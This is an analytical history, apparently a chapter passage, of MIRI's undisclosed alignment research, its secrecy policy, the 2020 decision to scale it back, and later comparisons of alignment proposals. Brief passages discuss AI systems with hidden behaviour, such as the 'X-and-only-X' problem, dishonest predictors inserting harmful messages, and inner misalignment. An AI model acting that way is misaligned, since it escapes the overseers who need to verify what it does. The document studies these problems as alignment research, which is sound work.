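People can feel less confused about a problem when they are just as confused as before. When Soares described the progress of the undisclosed work in 2019, his example was realizing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. This may have been a real advance, since mathematicians often make progress this way, or it may have been a neat way of describing three problems that remained as hard as before. In Soares's own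 examples, the proof of deconfusion was that other people took up the new concepts and stopped making the old mistakes. MIRI could not get this evidence from outsiders while it kept the concepts to itself.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In April 2017, MIRI said it would keep the exploratory work private until at least late that year and would reconsider in the fall. The broader policy Soares announced in November 2018 had no end date and applied to most results from anyone at MIRI. MIRI would now release a result only if it had a reason to, usually a specific benefit to safety.

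One purpose was to save time. Soares thought half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers but deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them, and concluded that they were not getting much out of his explanations. He also thought researchers concentrate better when they don't have to imagine how their work will look to others, and compared this to startups that develop a product in secret.

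MIRI also worried that its discoveries could help others build AGI faster. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps track of its rounding errors by calculating with ranges. Given a number between 1.99 and 2.01, for example, it calculates that the square root lies between 1.410 and 1.418. The method makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers developed machine learning, even though nobody can recognize a cat with it alone. Soares thought it would be very hard to know in advance which of the two a successful theory of alignment would resemble.

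A third benefit, according to Soares, was freer thinking. Many of MIRI's researchers had noticed that they flinched away from an idea if they hadn't yet considered how someone might misuse it. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep them confidential. The new policy let them have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and Soares did not claim that the closed sessions had led to better results. David Manheim replied to Bensinger that the same thing happens in biosecurity, where people who work on preventing an attack can't openly discuss what they are afraid of.

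MIRI's worry about speeding up AI is in tension with the shorter forecasts that led it into this research. Soares acknowledged that if AGI was close, a new theory would have little time to make AI more powerful, and he wrote that most of the value of MIRI's work would then come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He kept the secrecy policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would come, and he did not want a plan that was safe only if it came soon. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it meant that MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy mainly in case AGI was far off, even though it was hurrying because AGI might be close.

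### The costs

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and harder to raise money. It would get less feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere, and others would have fewer of its ideas to build on. Secrecy would also cause practical and social trouble. MIRI planned to make up for some of the damage to recruiting, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full. It could accept them in 2018 because it had more money than before and no longer saw outreach as its job.

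Several people who replied to Bensinger accepted the argument but pointed to people the policy would hurt. Ben Pace found the policy sensible for a group that wanted only to make progress, but "a very bad strategy" for building a research field. Alexander Turner, who was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI system does, said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew. John Maxwell saw some value in such duplication. He mentioned that NASA has had three teams write the same software independently, on the theory that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two groups that work on alignment separately might also catch each other's errors if they eventually compare their work.

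Donald Hobson was concerned about newcomers because, if AGI was still fairly distant, many of the people who would make the important discoveries had not yet started their careers. A student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to learn and to find out whether they were suited to it. He suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

Soares's own example of Faraday and Maxwell supports these critics. Faraday published his research for decades, and Maxwell, a younger scientist who had read it, made sense of it. MIRI in effect planned to do both jobs itself. Soares did leave one exception, which was that MIRI might share its ideas early with a project that had good intentions, strong security habits and an interest in deconfusion.

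### Hiring

Until 2017, MIRI had intended to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. It now planned to add about ten researchers in two years and wanted mostly software engineers. In December 2017 it announced the first two: Jesse Liptrap, a former Google engineer with a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup.

MIRI hired slowly at first. By November 2018 it had a net gain of only two research staff, though it still called a gain of ten "doable (though ambitious)" (MIRI 2018). It then widened the search. Applicants needed roughly the ability of a very good Google programmer, but they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. MIRI found most applicants through four-and-a-half-day workshops run with the Center for Applied Rationality. It held eight in 2019 and planned ten for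 2020.

By December 2019, MIRI had eight more researchers than at the end of 2017, counting one on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February. This was close to its goal, and MIRI expected to add about ten more people by the end of 2021. Not all of the new staff worked on undisclosed research. Evan Hubinger, for instance, published his plans for studying inner alignment.

Most of the growth came late. If MIRI was up two people in November 2018 and eight in December 2019, about six of the eight arrived in the roughly 13 months between. MIRI therefore had less time than the program's dates suggest to test whether more engineers would mean faster progress. Many of the new staff had been there for less than two years when Soares gave up on the project, and much of their last year fell during a pandemic.

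### What donors could judge

Ben Hoskin, an outside donor who reviewed AI safety groups every year under the name Larks, compared what each organization produced with what it spent, so he needed research he could read. In December 2017, he saw the work of MIRI, to which he had donated for many years, as a long shot that depended on MIRI's particular view of the future, but he called the institute "basically irreplaceable".

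A year later he stopped. Hoskin thought MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces such as "Embedded Agency". He did not want to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas for the sake of a donation, but he also didn't think donors should pay people simply for saying that their secret work was important. A group might instead be silent because it had nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or was doing something it wanted to hide. He concluded that he could not give "in good faith" without more disclosure, and noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves.

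Hoskin had not changed his mind by 2019. He agreed that MIRI's researchers were intelligent, and took this as a sign that they at least believed in what they were doing. But he pointed out that talented groups have spent years in isolation on work that turned out to be pointless. He also gave little weight to Soares's admission that progress had been slow, because he thought such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or sales-minded an organization is. That seems too dismissive. An organization asking for money has little reason to make its work sound worse than it is, so bad news from MIRI was more believable than good news would have been.

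One of Hoskin's readers defended MIRI by arguing that few outsiders had checked its research even when it was public, so donors had lost less than they thought. This is partly true, but Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016, and a positive review of logical induction helped persuade it to make a much larger grant the next year. Another reader, a researcher whom MIRI funded, pointed out that donors could still judge MIRI on what it published. But that would mean assigning no value to the undisclosed research, which was the main thing MIRI was expanding.

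Hoskin suggested a compromise in which a few large donors would read the private work and tell the others whether it deserved support. He saw no sign that MIRI was doing this. MIRI had done something similar in 2016, when it presented logical induction in person to two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers before there was a paper. Such reviewers might have misjudged the new research, as MIRI believed some had misjudged the old, but outsiders would have had at least one opinion from someone not responsible for the research.

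### Secrecy among colleagues

MIRI defended the policy on the assumption that researchers could talk freely to each other. But Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, writes that as forecasts shortened, many of her colleagues moved to secret projects she learned almost nothing about. She says managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since even an evasive answer would reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing something similar.

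If this is accurate, the arrangement was a poor fit for research whose best moments came from noticing that different problems were the same. An executive can connect two people only after recognizing what their projects have in common, and often nobody sees that until the two have talked. Soares wrote in 2018 that useful connections kept appearing between strands of research that had looked unrelated. So either some researchers talked to each other, or he was one of the few people who could see enough of the work to make the connections.

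Taylor also says that people at MIRI discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that open discussion could bring it closer. She thought AGI was probably further off than MIRI's leaders believed, and felt considerable pressure to change her mind. She writes that constant suggestions that ordinary acts could endanger the world contributed to a mental health crisis she had in October 2017, after she left MIRI. If other staff felt the same pressure, MIRI would have heard fewer objections to the forecast that its new plans were partly based on.

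Soares replied that he was sorry about her experience and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He thought she had misunderstood him in some conversations, and said this had happened regularly before she left. His examples concerned some of Yudkowsky's remarks and his own ideas about how AGI might be used safely. He did not specifically dispute her account of the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

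Her account covers only the first months of the program. She had left by July 2017, more than a year before MIRI announced its general policy, and the rules may have relaxed later. In 2019, MIRI said it had little hierarchy and let researchers form their own views about what to work on. Demski, who stayed much longer and published a good deal of his own work, later said that some research should be secret but that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on working in secret.

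## The December 2020 verdict on the undisclosed research

MIRI reported on the undisclosed directions about once a year. Each report described slow progress and was more pessimistic than the last. By December 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that the work was progressing too slowly to deserve their main efforts.

### Three reports

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new research and its software "steady and significant". It said the pace was "in line with our high expectations" but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. MIRI was still very excited about the work and wanted more people working on it to speed it up.

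The December 2019 report was more mixed. Soares felt less confused each week, usually because he and his colleagues had studied an obstacle for hours and realized they had been thinking about it wrongly. But he had expected more exciting results by then, and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. He now expected such results "reasonably soon". MIRI thought it likely, though far from guaranteed, that the next few years would go well.

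A year later, MIRI said that its senior staff had done more of this research and become more pessimistic about it. MIRI summed up 2020 as "limited progress".

A year without exciting results should have lowered Soares's confidence, but perhaps not by this much. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that in December 2019 he thought the program was 70 percent likely to be on a productive track. Suppose also that a productive program has a 60 percent chance of an exciting result within a year, and an unproductive one has a 5 percent chance. After a year with no such result, the chance that the program is productive is:

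(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 50 percent

That is a large drop, but many researchers would carry on at even odds. MIRI's leaders didn't, and their decision also depended on how much time they thought they had.

In March 2020, many of the researchers left Berkeley because of the pandemic and formed groups that lived and worked together in the countryside. MIRI thought these groups got feedback faster and changed course more readily, and it cited the shift away from the undisclosed research directions as the biggest example. An outsider might equally suspect that moving during a pandemic had slowed the research.

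### What Soares meant by failure

By failure, Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky had lost their hope in the research, so his verdict was about how two people planned to spend their time. He did not report a false theorem or a bad experimental result. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

He also applied a harder test than deconfusion, the goal MIRI had announced in 2018. By his own account, he was becoming less confused every week in 2019. In 2020 he described the goal as "pragmatically-feasible foundations for alignable AI" and wanted projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI built on such foundations. That requires a finished theory, a practical way to use it, and developers who choose it over gradient descent, so a program could easily do well at deconfusion and still fail this test.

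Soares did not know why the project had failed, but he named three possible causes. They have quite different consequences:

| Possible cause | What it would mean for a rescue attempt | What it would mean for other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI carried out the work badly | A better-run attempt might succeed | The ideas may still be worth trying |
| The subject is inherently difficult | More effort might help, but slowly | Other alternatives to gradient descent may be just as hard |
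| The underlying theory is flawed | It would probably fail too | They should avoid these ideas |

The public evidence doesn't settle why the research failed. MIRI's complaint about software development in 2018 suggests problems of execution, as does the late arrival of most of the new staff. The remaining hope for the theory suggests that nobody had found a fatal flaw in it. But the causes can be hard to tell apart from inside a project. Programmers building on a mistaken idea will keep running into obstacles, which can look for years like slow engineering or a hard subject.

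### The deadline as a stopping rule

Part of the reason Soares gave for losing hope was that alignment research has a deadline. If the work is going slowly enough, he argued, researchers are better off giving up and moving to something that has a real chance of being ready for the first AGI. He didn't put this in mathematical form, but a simple version is:

chance of success = chance that the approach is sound × chance of finishing before AGI

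Researchers should leave a program when the same effort would have a higher chance of success elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose the chance that nobody has built AGI is 60 percent after 10 years, 40 percent after 15, and 10 percent after 30.

| Option | Chance that it is sound | Years needed | Chance of finishing before AGI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the current program | 60% | 30 | 10% | 6% |
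| Switch to a new plan | 20% | 10 | 60% | 12% |
| Stay, but work twice as fast | 60% | 15 | 40% | 24% |

The current program is three times as likely to be sound as the new plan, but the researchers should still leave it because it will probably finish too late. Without a deadline, they should stay. They should also stay if they can double their speed, which is why it mattered so much to MIRI whether more engineers would speed up the research.

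The weak point in this argument, as it applies to MIRI, is that in December 2020 MIRI had no new plan to switch to. It was still looking for one. Suppose that a search takes two years and has a one in three chance of finding a plan as good as the one in the table. The researchers would then need 12 years in all. If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI takes longer than that, the search leads to success with a probability of:

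1/3 × 20 percent × 50 percent ≈ 3 percent

This is worse than the 6 percent from staying. With these numbers, the search is worthwhile only if it has a more than 60 percent chance of finding such a plan. MIRI had little reason to be that confident, since it was pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen. The decision makes more sense if Soares and Yudkowsky thought the old program's chances were far below 6 percent. It also makes more sense because MIRI could do both, and some of its staff stayed with the old research while its leaders searched.

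The argument also depends on past speed being a good guide to future speed, which MIRI had given a reason to doubt. In December 2019 it told donors that years often pass between sizable results in research of this kind, and that sudden cascades of progress sometimes follow. Logical induction had come about in much this way.

MIRI (2024) later extended the deadline argument to the whole field, in a strategy update by Bourgon, who had become chief executive. He wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. One reader objected that conceptual progress is often invisible until it arrives, as in Einstein's and Newton's best years, and that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop their own approach to alignment. The objection is fair against anyone who treats slow progress as proof that a program is doomed. It is less useful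 for planning, because people remember the stuck projects that had a breakthrough and forget those that never did.

MIRI published no forecast with the 2020 verdict, so nobody can check how short a deadline Soares had in mind. When it polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away, and the average was 14.6 years. AI's rapid progress since 2020 makes it more plausible that time was short, but it doesn't show whether searching for a new plan was the best use of that time.

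### What happened to the project

MIRI did not close the project in December 2020. Some of the project's staff left, partly because MIRI was moving away from research they were particularly suited for. Others tried to rescue the project by looking for mistakes in their approach, and still others turned to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so it wasn't planning to shrink much. It considered hosting a wide range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or using ideas from the old research in a different form in future plans.

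According to Bourgon, MIRI continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 another employee mentioned a team, separate from agent foundations, that had worked continuously since 2017. The team's work may have been one of the rescue attempts. MIRI has not announced that any of the attempts succeeded.

### Cartesian frames

Agent foundations research continued throughout, and MIRI named two new theories as its most interesting public work of 2020. One of these, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, describes an agent without assuming in advance, as AIXI does, where the agent ends and its environment begins. It starts with a set of possible worlds and a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell is the world that results.

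| The agent's options | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Never take one | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take one only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take one only if it stays dry | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |

The last two rows of the table show that the agent can observe the weather, because they let it act differently in rain and in dry weather. An agent with only the first two rows couldn't observe it. In general, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it can also choose to follow one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. It can control a fact if one of its options makes the fact true and another makes it false, whatever the environment does.

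Garrabrant proved that no agent can both observe and control the same fact. If an agent choosing whether to take an umbrella could also observe whether it takes it, it would have the impossible option "leave the umbrella if I take it, and take it if I leave it". This result bears on a difficulty from the 2014 agenda, that an agent reasoning about predictions or proofs of its own actions can seem to know its choice before making it.

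The same set of worlds can also have many tables. One might treat a whole household as the agent, and another might treat one member as the agent and everyone else as part of the environment. This gave Garrabrant a way to define a subagent, which he and Demski had discussed only informally in "Embedded Agency". But a Cartesian frame doesn't specify which row an agent should choose or how the agent can learn what is in the table, so it is a language for stating the problem of embedded agency rather than a solution.

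### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel to deal with a world too complicated for the agent to model. The main guarantees for an ordinary Bayesian learner depend on one of its hypotheses being correct, and an agent smaller than its world can't assume that one is.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things open. Instead of one set of probabilities it allows a whole range of them. For example, it might hold that the chance of rain is always somewhere between 20 and 60 percent, and make no claim about what moves it within that range. The agent judges each action by its worst case:

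value of an action = lowest expected payoff over the whole range

It then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 percent. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 points in any weather, while going without one is worth 10 points if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. Without an umbrella, the agent can expect 8 points if the chance of rain is 20 percent and 4 points if it is 60 percent. The worst case is 4, so it takes the umbrella. If the range were 10 to 30 percent instead, the worst case would be 7 and it would leave the umbrella at home.

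A hypothesis of this sort can be true even when the agent can't model the real process that makes it rain, so the learner can have guarantees without a perfect model of its world. But when the range is wide, the agent may be so cautious that it gives up a lot to protect itself against cases that never happen.

MIRI was interested in the theory mainly because it seemed to apply to so many topics, including decision theory, reflection and the combination of probability with logic. Kosoy hoped it would eventually let researchers apply learning theory to "many problems which previously seemed incompatible with it". MIRI did not present either theory as a solution to alignment.

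### How long agent foundations lasted at MIRI

After the December 2020 announcement, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that it was scaling back only the research directions it had started in 2017. He was correcting a reader who, like some others, thought MIRI had given up on agent foundations. The reader had used "agent foundations" for any attempt to understand the basic nature of agency, which would include the undisclosed work. MIRI meant the problems in its 2014 agenda and in "Embedded Agency", and it had chosen the name partly to distinguish them from the machine learning agenda.

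The misreading also had consequences outside MIRI. An alignment researcher later complained that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed.

From then on, however, MIRI gave the program modest support, keeping the team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that researchers were still working on these problems, but that MIRI's leaders saw no line of research promising enough to focus the whole organization on. Another employee said in 2023 that the work had stuttered as the team went remote and its membership changed, but had never stopped.

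The team left at the end of June 2024, three and a half years after the verdict on the undisclosed directions. By then MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more and more pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

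MIRI spoke of "parting ways", while Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to this decision, and then to looking for money and work.

The deadline argument also ended MIRI's involvement in agent foundations, although that program had a much better public record than the undisclosed research. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the same announcement, which is consistent with a rule like Soares's because good research can still come too late.

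Several members of the team have since regrouped at Resolution, an organization that works on automating alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as colleagues. He largely accepts the premise of the deadline argument, that the research is unlikely to be very useful if people build superintelligence soon. He generally puts a higher priority on delaying or stopping the race toward it. But he sees some value in continuing, and hopes AI can speed up the work. If it can, the research might take far fewer years than it would have when MIRI gave up on it.

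### Later explanations

Soares and Yudkowsky have said little in public about why the undisclosed project failed. In 2022 Bensinger gave his understanding of their views, warning that neither had checked it. He wrote that they considered their past alignment research a failure because, although some of it had produced results, these were coming too slowly for them to believe the research would help humanity survive. He thought the 2017 research might still deserve "a tiny scrap of hope", enough for someone to fund it but not enough for MIRI to build its plans around it. His account repeats the deadline argument and adds nothing about the research itself.

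By early 2024, both men believed that people should not try to solve alignment with their present intelligence. They preferred to make people smarter first, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave the problem to the enhanced humans. Of the three causes Soares named in 2020, the difficulty of the subject fits this view best. But the view concerns alignment research in general, and they may have come to it for reasons that had little to do with their own project.

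Demski blamed MIRI's secrecy. He thought secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret work could do any good. There was always an idea at MIRI that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned what. His criticism suggests a failure of execution, but it is only indirect evidence about the engineering work because he is known mainly for agent foundations.

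None of these people described an algorithm that MIRI tried or a test that it failed, and MIRI has apparently never published a technical post-mortem. On its website, MIRI now says of its work as a whole that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some areas of research, nobody really knows what MIRI attempted or how it turned out. Other researchers could therefore spend years on an approach MIRI had already found hopeless.

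Whether MIRI should publish more depends on why the research failed, which MIRI could not determine. If the theory was flawed, MIRI could describe it at little risk and save others from trying it. If the problem was only in the execution, the ideas might still work and help someone build AGI sooner, which was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping them private.

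## Whether MIRI held its own work to the standards it set for others

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders gave up on their main line of research without becoming any more hopeful about other people's. They may have judged both by the same strict standard, or they may have judged their own work more leniently until it became hopeless. MIRI never published a list of requirements for alignment proposals, but between 2017 and 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares kept raising the same four questions about them: whether a plan addresses the central difficulty, whether it holds up under strong optimization, whether its argument is explicit enough to attack, and whether it can be ready in time.

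### The central difficulty

In a 2022 essay, Soares assessed whether each of more than a dozen approaches would help with what he considers a central part of alignment. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while whatever kept it pointed at the right goal will not carry over nearly as well. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, published just before, he explained that working out how to aim an AGI at all looked harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

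A plan could pass this test even if Soares expected it to fail. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, and that people could therefore learn to recognize the concepts in an alien mind. Soares doubted this, but he counted the work as a real attempt because, if Wentworth was right, people might be able to find a concept inside an AGI and direct the system toward it. He did not count Eric Drexler's plan to divide AI into many narrow services, because it tries to avoid building the sort of system that causes the problem. He also rejected a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, because nobody had explained why truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn better than any other goal.

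By his count, about three approaches that MIRI supported were working on part of the problem, and one or two others might help if they were extremely successful. Two more could make AI slightly safer. At least nine either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it.

MIRI's own researchers did so well that the result looks suspicious. Soares attributes this to MIRI funding, or offering to fund, almost everyone whose work he thinks would help if it succeeded. If so, the good opinion came before the support. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because the same few people form the opinions and decide on the support.

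### Strong optimization

Yudkowsky explained the second test in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer security expert and a philanthropist. The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave. Only one in 10^2,300 is bad, so someone who tried a billion random inputs every second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one quickly.

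When an AI system searches hard for ways to achieve its goal, it covers a huge number of possibilities and may find the rare ones its designers overlooked. This makes the search dangerous even if no one means harm.

The expert's example of a good defense is the way computers check passwords. A nervous programmer encrypts the list of passwords and hides the key somewhere else, then perhaps hides a key to that key. But someone who can read the whole disk gets all the passwords. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. Then the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that if an AGI system would hurt people once it became powerful enough, its builders should design a different system instead of adding safeguards.

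MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which he wrote in March 2018, applied the test to Christiano's work. Christiano proposed training an AI to imitate a person, letting many copies of it work together on harder questions, and then training a new AI to imitate the group. Repeating these steps should produce increasingly capable systems that keep the person's good intentions.

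Yudkowsky objected that a group can do things that none of its members understand. He imagined agents who live for a single day, starting with only arithmetic and learning algebra by evening. If a large enough group of them somehow invented an advanced way to train neural networks, no member could tell whether the group was using it for good or harm, so the members' good intentions could not guide its use.

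Yudkowsky also described an "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Training that rewards the visible result does not rule out other, hidden behavior. A perfect imitation of a good person would avoid this problem. Yudkowsky found that idea exciting, but he thought only an extremely powerful AI could produce such an imitation.

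Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real. He did not rely on perfect imitation, and he hoped to catch hidden extras by having a smarter system examine a weaker one's reasoning. Doing this is called informed oversight, and it was one of the eight problems on MIRI's own machine learning agenda.

### An argument that others can attack

Yudkowsky mainly complained that he could not find any concrete version of amplification in which all the parts worked at once. Christiano had an answer to each problem Yudkowsky raised, but the answer seemed to make some other problem worse. For instance, perfect imitation took too much computation, and imitation that took less gave up the guarantee that had made the idea attractive.

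The expert in MIRI's dialogue describes what a good argument would look like. She asks the philanthropist to write down why a system is safe, using only neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" does not qualify, since it only says that the attack fails. She would accept this pair of claims:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it about as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin flips.
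- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

Anyone can now work out the risk. Fifty coin flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, so a trillion guesses would succeed in about one in 1,100 attacks. The expert then breaks down the second claim, specifying that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart and that the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once for less than a month. That allows at most about 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. A critic who doubts the conclusion can point to the number they think is wrong.

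Yudkowsky admitted he was still trying to do this for AGI himself. He offered a sample statement about which networks gradient descent would and would not find, then said it still contained too much wishful language.

In a sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the philanthropist has invested in a company that wants to build trading drones. The company is putting off its security plan because it doesn't yet know exactly what it will have to secure. The expert is horrified. She says every startup's plan turns out to be wrong, but writing one down shows the founders whether their beliefs are consistent, which to test first, and which results should alarm them.

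### Time and cost

The expert also warns that a robust system of a new kind takes longer to build than a careless one. She estimates at least two more years or 50 percent more time, whichever is less, and calls this very optimistic. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a six-year project at least eight. Careless competitors with the same tools will usually finish first.

Yudkowsky had the same worry about the computing cost of amplification. As he understood one version, Christiano would train a million different predictors in the hope that at least one was honest, and weed out the others by comparing their predictions with what real people did. Yudkowsky tried to estimate how long this would take. A dishonest predictor might give harmful messages a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. To do so, it has to take only a millionth of the probability away from the correct messages,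 so each comparison makes it look very slightly worse than an honest predictor. After a million comparisons, its credibility relative to the honest one has fallen to:

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 37 percent

Bringing this down to one in a thousand takes about seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky doubled the number because, among a million predictors, some dishonest ones would get lucky. Each comparison required a person to think for a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of human work.

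He could accept a system that ran 20 times slower than its rivals, but not one that ran a million times slower. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless, but he expected a clever method to need far fewer comparisons. He also said the million predictors had been only one possible approach, and that he had since become pessimistic about it.

### Hubinger's four criteria

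Evan Hubinger, who had led the paper on learned optimization, published the survey "An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI" while he worked at MIRI. In MIRI's December 2020 announcement, he listed the four criteria he had used. Two of them, outer alignment (the right training objective) and inner alignment (a system that pursues that objective), came from the earlier paper. The other two were training competitiveness, which means that a team could build the system without falling behind less careful teams, and performance competitiveness, which means that the finished system works well enough that people don't need a less safe one.

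These were Hubinger's own criteria and never an official MIRI standard. He applied them to proposals based on current machine learning, so he had no reason to score agent foundations or the undisclosed directions. Still, the criteria separate issues that the question about time combines. For example, a team might finish a safe system on schedule but find it too weak to be useful.

### The three programs under the same tests

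The table applies all eight tests to MIRI's own work.

| Test | Agent foundations | Machine learning agenda | Undisclosed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the central difficulty | In part | In part | Yes, in its stated aim |
| Holds under strong optimization | Some theorems do, but there is no full design | Only quantilization, within limits | Unknown |
| Explicit enough to attack | The theorems are, but the path to safe AI is not | Yes, as a list of problems | No |
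| Arrives in time | No, at the past rate | Unclear | No |
| Outer alignment | Little progress | The main subject, unsolved | Unknown |
| Inner alignment | Described, unsolved | Not one of the eight problems | An apparent aim, result unknown |
| Training competitiveness | No system to train | Possible, untested | Not a goal |
| Performance competitiveness | No system to use | Doubtful for hard tasks | Hoped for, never shown |

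In 2022 Soares gave Garrabrant's and Kosoy's work partial credit for addressing the central difficulty, since people who are less confused about minds should find it easier to aim one. In 2018 Christiano thought that agent foundations would help at least a little, but he called it "procrastinating on the key difficulties", most of which he expected to come up again in any approach.

The machine learning agenda gets a mixed result by Soares's later judgments. It was meant to produce methods that would keep working after large gains in capability, which is close to what he asks for. But one of its eight problems was how to get a system to ask about ambiguous cases, and in 2022 Soares called that idea "shallow", meaning worth trying but not addressing the core issues. He also thought that research on eliciting what an AI system knows, a successor to informed oversight, mostly assumed the hard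 problem away.

The undisclosed research directions do best on this test, because a general method for building AI with reasoning that people can follow would make AI much easier to aim. A critic arguing as Soares did might still have objected that MIRI was avoiding the problem by replacing the systems that cause it.

**Strong optimization.** Logical induction and FairBot have the kind of guarantees Yudkowsky wanted, which hold even against traders and opponents that nobody has thought of. But these guarantees apply only to single parts of an agent, and MIRI never found a satisfactory design for the part that lets people switch the agent off. In the machine learning agenda, quantilization also has a guarantee, but it is weak over many decisions or on very hard tasks. The agenda's other seven problems had no solution to test. MIRI published no design from its undisclosed work.

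**Explicitness.** Anyone can check the proofs in agent foundations. The argument that they will lead to safe AI is much vaguer because Soares did not connect each result to a particular kind of failure. Taylor and her colleagues described the problems on their agenda with examples of how existing methods fail, and Taylor stated her assumptions about future AI. They had no safety argument for a finished system, but critics could see what they were trying to do. For the undisclosed directions, MIRI described only themes and tools.

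Soares wrote in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them. He allowed that early breakthroughs might shorten this, or that 50 people might succeed where three to six had not. In 2020 he had also judged the undisclosed research directions too slow. MIRI did too little work on the machine learning agenda for anyone to estimate its speed.

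**Outer and inner alignment.** Agent foundations made little progress on giving machines good goals, as MIRI's own low scores for value specification show. It did better at describing inner alignment, mostly in the 2019 paper on learned optimization, but that paper offered no solution. In the machine learning agenda, MIRI focused mainly on specifying good goals and assumed that training would work roughly as intended. In its undisclosed work, MIRI hoped to find a limit on internal optimization, which would help with inner alignment. It has not reported what it learned or how it would have chosen the system's goals.

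**Competitiveness.** Agent foundations produced nothing that anyone could train or use. Solutions to the machine learning problems might have required few extra resources, because they would have added to methods developers already had. But some candidate solutions needed an enormous number of questions, and imitation or quantilization might have been too weak for the hardest tasks. In its undisclosed work, MIRI aimed for broad usefulness rather than speed or convenience.

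Only two entries in the table begin with "yes", and they concern an aim and a list of questions. MIRI would not have been satisfied with any of the three programs as a plan for aligning an AGI.

### The case for a double standard

MIRI did not hold its own research to the standard Yudkowsky set for Christiano's. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to explain how all the parts of his proposal would work at once. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that the value of MIRI's new work was visible "mostly via abstract arguments", with little support from demonstrations. He said MIRI had long-term models of which small achievements indicate progress, but he did not publish them. If MIRI could count becoming less confused as success, Christiano could have claimed the same for amplification, and his critics could at least read what he had written.

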